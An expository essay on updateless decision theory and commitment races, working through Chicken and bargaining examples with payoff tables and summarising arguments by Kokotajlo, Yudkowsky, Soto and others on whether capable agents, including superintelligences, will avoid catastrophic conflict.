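Game theorists call the test that Alice's threat fails subgame perfection. The game between her and Bob has two Nash equilibria. In one, Bob steals and Alice lets it go. In the other, Bob doesn't steal because Alice would punish a theft. Bob would then do worse by stealing, and Alice loses nothing by being willing to punish, because no theft takes place.

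Standard game theory rejects the second equilibrium because Alice wouldn't want to punish Bob after a theft. It requires subgame perfection, meaning each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach if they follow their plans. Like separability, this requirement ignores how the players reached a given point. An updateless agent requires only that its plan was best at the start, so it can keep the second equilibrium.

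### When Bob is updateless too

Bob could also choose a policy without regard to Alice's. He might resolve to steal no matter how she would respond, expecting her to give up on punishing him once she realises that it won't stop him.

| | Bob steals regardless | Bob steals only if Alice would let it go |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice would punish** | Alice −30, Bob −40 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| **Alice would let it go** | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |

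Alice does best to let it go if she knows Bob's policy is fixed, and Bob does best to leave her alone if he knows hers is. Each therefore wants the other to adjust. If neither does, they end up in the top left corner, the worst result for both.

A similar problem arises in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both face the same choices and payoffs. Suppose a driver gets 1 for driving straight while the other swerves, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving while the other drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins against anyone who updates. An updateless driver doesn't need to do this if the other driver can work out its policy.

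Suppose each driver can either commit to daring, whatever the other's policy is, or wait to learn that policy and respond to it. If both wait, both swerve. Let *p* be the probability a driver assigns to the other having committed. Committing is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*, and waiting is worth −*p*, so committing is better if *p* is below 1/10.

| Probability that the other has committed | Value of committing | Value of waiting |
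|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.89 | −0.01 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 30% | −2.30 | −0.30 |

If each driver starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the other will commit, both commit, expecting to average 0.45, and both get −10. Each has followed the best policy under their own prior. If drivers in a large population could learn how many others commit, the share who commit might settle at 10%, where committing and not committing have the same expected payoff and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. But they would have to learn this before choosing a policy, and each is trying to choose before taking the others into account.

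Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a race to make commitments as early as possible. "Early" means early in an agent's own thinking, not in clock time. An agent has an advantage if it settles its policy before it learns what the other will do. Kokotajlo calls agents that look only at future consequences both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats because they don't care how their options came to be so bad. He compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong reason to do it quickly.

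Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might not wait even if they saw the crash coming. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, he says, but each benefits individually from committing sooner, while it still knows less. He isn't certain that the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

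Two updateless drivers don't have to crash. Suppose they are exact copies and know it, and each commits with probability *m*, using its own random number. They crash with probability *m*². When exactly one commits, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1, and each driver is equally likely to be the one that commits, so these outcomes average to zero. The policy is therefore worth −10*m*² to each driver, which is highest when *m* is zero, so neither commits. UDT handles this case the same way as the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. The danger of a crash arises when the drivers reason differently enough that neither can treat its own choice as determining the other's.

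Demski has described the difficulty in terms of a veil of ignorance. An updateless agent coordinates with its other possible selves by going back to what it knew before they diverged, which works because they share a prior. Two separate agents have no common starting point, and the less each allows itself to know, the less reason there is to expect their assumptions to match.

### Two ideas of a fair share

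Agents can get into the same trouble while trying to be reasonable. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Say Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice values every unit equally, while Bob has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains by giving them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob. So each gets two thirds of their maximum, about 67 for Alice and 33 for Bob.

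If Alice insists on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share and Bob on his Nash share, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully. If they swapped standards, they would demand only 83 units and there would be no conflict.

One response is to make conflict less damaging without first agreeing on what is fair. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Making conflict less damaging doesn't achieve this on its own. If the payoff from a crash in chicken were −3 instead of −10, drivers would commit whenever *p* was below 1/3, and if the share of committed drivers rose to that level, each would average −0.33 instead of −0.10. So the agents also have to bargain as though conflict were still as damaging as before.

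### Making threats unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Suppose he and another person can share $10 if they agree on a split, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person insists on $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person would get slightly less than $5 on average.

| Amount demanded | Chance that he agrees (just under) | Average for the person demanding | Average for him |
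|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

When two agents are splitting $10 and one always refuses demands for more than $5, the other can't gain by making such a demand, however early they commit to it. But if the other demands $9 anyway, the one who refuses loses the $1 he would have got by accepting.

The same method works in chicken. Suppose that when Bob has committed to daring, Alice usually swerves but dares with probability *d*. Bob's expected payoff from committing is then (1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × 10 = 1 − 11*d*, so he would rather not commit if *d* is above 1/11. If *d* is 1/11, Alice loses 20/11 on average, or about 1.8, against a driver who has committed anyway, compared with 1 if she always swerved.

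Whether resisting at random is worth it depends on the other drivers. Suppose some take Alice's policy into account and the rest commit regardless. If she always swerves, every driver commits and she gets −1. If she dares one time in eleven, only those who commit regardless do so, and she does better than by always swerving as long as they make up less than 55% of drivers. If she always dared, they would have to make up less than 10%. Resisting at random therefore works for a much wider range of priors, but it still relies on many drivers having considered her policy before choosing theirs. If Bob committed because he assumed that Alice would swerve, he has made a mistake, but she still has to decide whether to risk a crash with him.

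Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for a single game into a general theory. Yudkowsky grants that he has no derivation from first principles, and says he was describing properties that a solution should have. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

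### Soto's argument

Soto had heard people say that conflicts between superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) won't be a problem because superintelligences will simply be updateless. In 2024, he responded that every agent faces a trade-off.

Suppose Alice intends to watch Bob and dare only if he swerves. She will never crash, because she always chooses the best response to what he does. But if Bob knows this, he will dare, because that makes her swerve. If she instead decides to dare whatever he does, he can't exploit her, but they will crash if he has decided the same.

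The trade-off applies to thinking as well as to watching. Alice can learn something about Bob's policy just by considering his incentives, and she may then respond in a way he has anticipated. So she might decide to commit after a few seconds' thought, based on vague opinions about what drivers are like. She could instead decide which information to respond to and which to ignore, since there are many degrees of updatelessness between the two extremes. But she has to choose a degree using what she already believes.

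In the version of chicken above, the choice depended on whether *p* was above or below 1/10. Soto argues that nothing outside the agent's prior determines where *p* should start. If Alice starts at 5% and Bob at 20%, she commits, he waits, and they avoid a crash. If both start at 5%, they crash, and if both start at 20%, neither commits. All of these drivers are updateless, so we can predict little about how two agents will interact just from knowing that both are updateless.

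He also suspects that agents who bet heavily on their priors may not last. Committing at *p* = 5% has a positive expected value, but if a crash is fatal and the 5% is accurate, only about 36% of drivers who do this will survive twenty encounters. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and go broke, while more cautious gamblers keep playing. He allows that agents who update might fare badly too, because others could exploit them until they had little left. He puts the chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily below 50%.

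### What Yudkowsky and Soto disagree about

In response to this argument, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He made one exception, for an agent facing someone who punishes it specifically for having learned something. He added that the punishment should also hurt the punisher, since otherwise it would just be a strategy for gain.

In chicken, this means that an updateless Alice gains nothing by refusing to watch Bob. If her best policy is to dare whatever he does, seeing him throw out his steering wheel won't make her swerve. If her best policy is to swerve if he throws it out, she needs to watch him.

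Soto agreed, and said that he also found it appealing to choose whatever looks best from the prior. He was concerned that Alice has to decide, before she learns something, how much her actions should depend on it, and that an agent with a different prior will decide differently.

So they don't disagree about whether an updateless agent can learn, or whether it should avoid information. Two drivers who both start at 5% can watch each other the whole time and know several seconds ahead that they will crash. Neither has any reason to wish it had looked away, and neither swerves, because each responds to what it sees exactly as its earlier self wanted. Yudkowsky's reply is correct about both drivers, even though they crash.

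Yudkowsky and Soto disagree about whether capable agents will have compatible policies when they meet. Yudkowsky expects that they will. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion about commitment races. Soto answers that greater intelligence doesn't help with every task. A stronger Go program is more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. To share Yudkowsky's expectation, Soto would need a separate argument that the ability to cooperate grows faster, and he says he has not found a convincing one.
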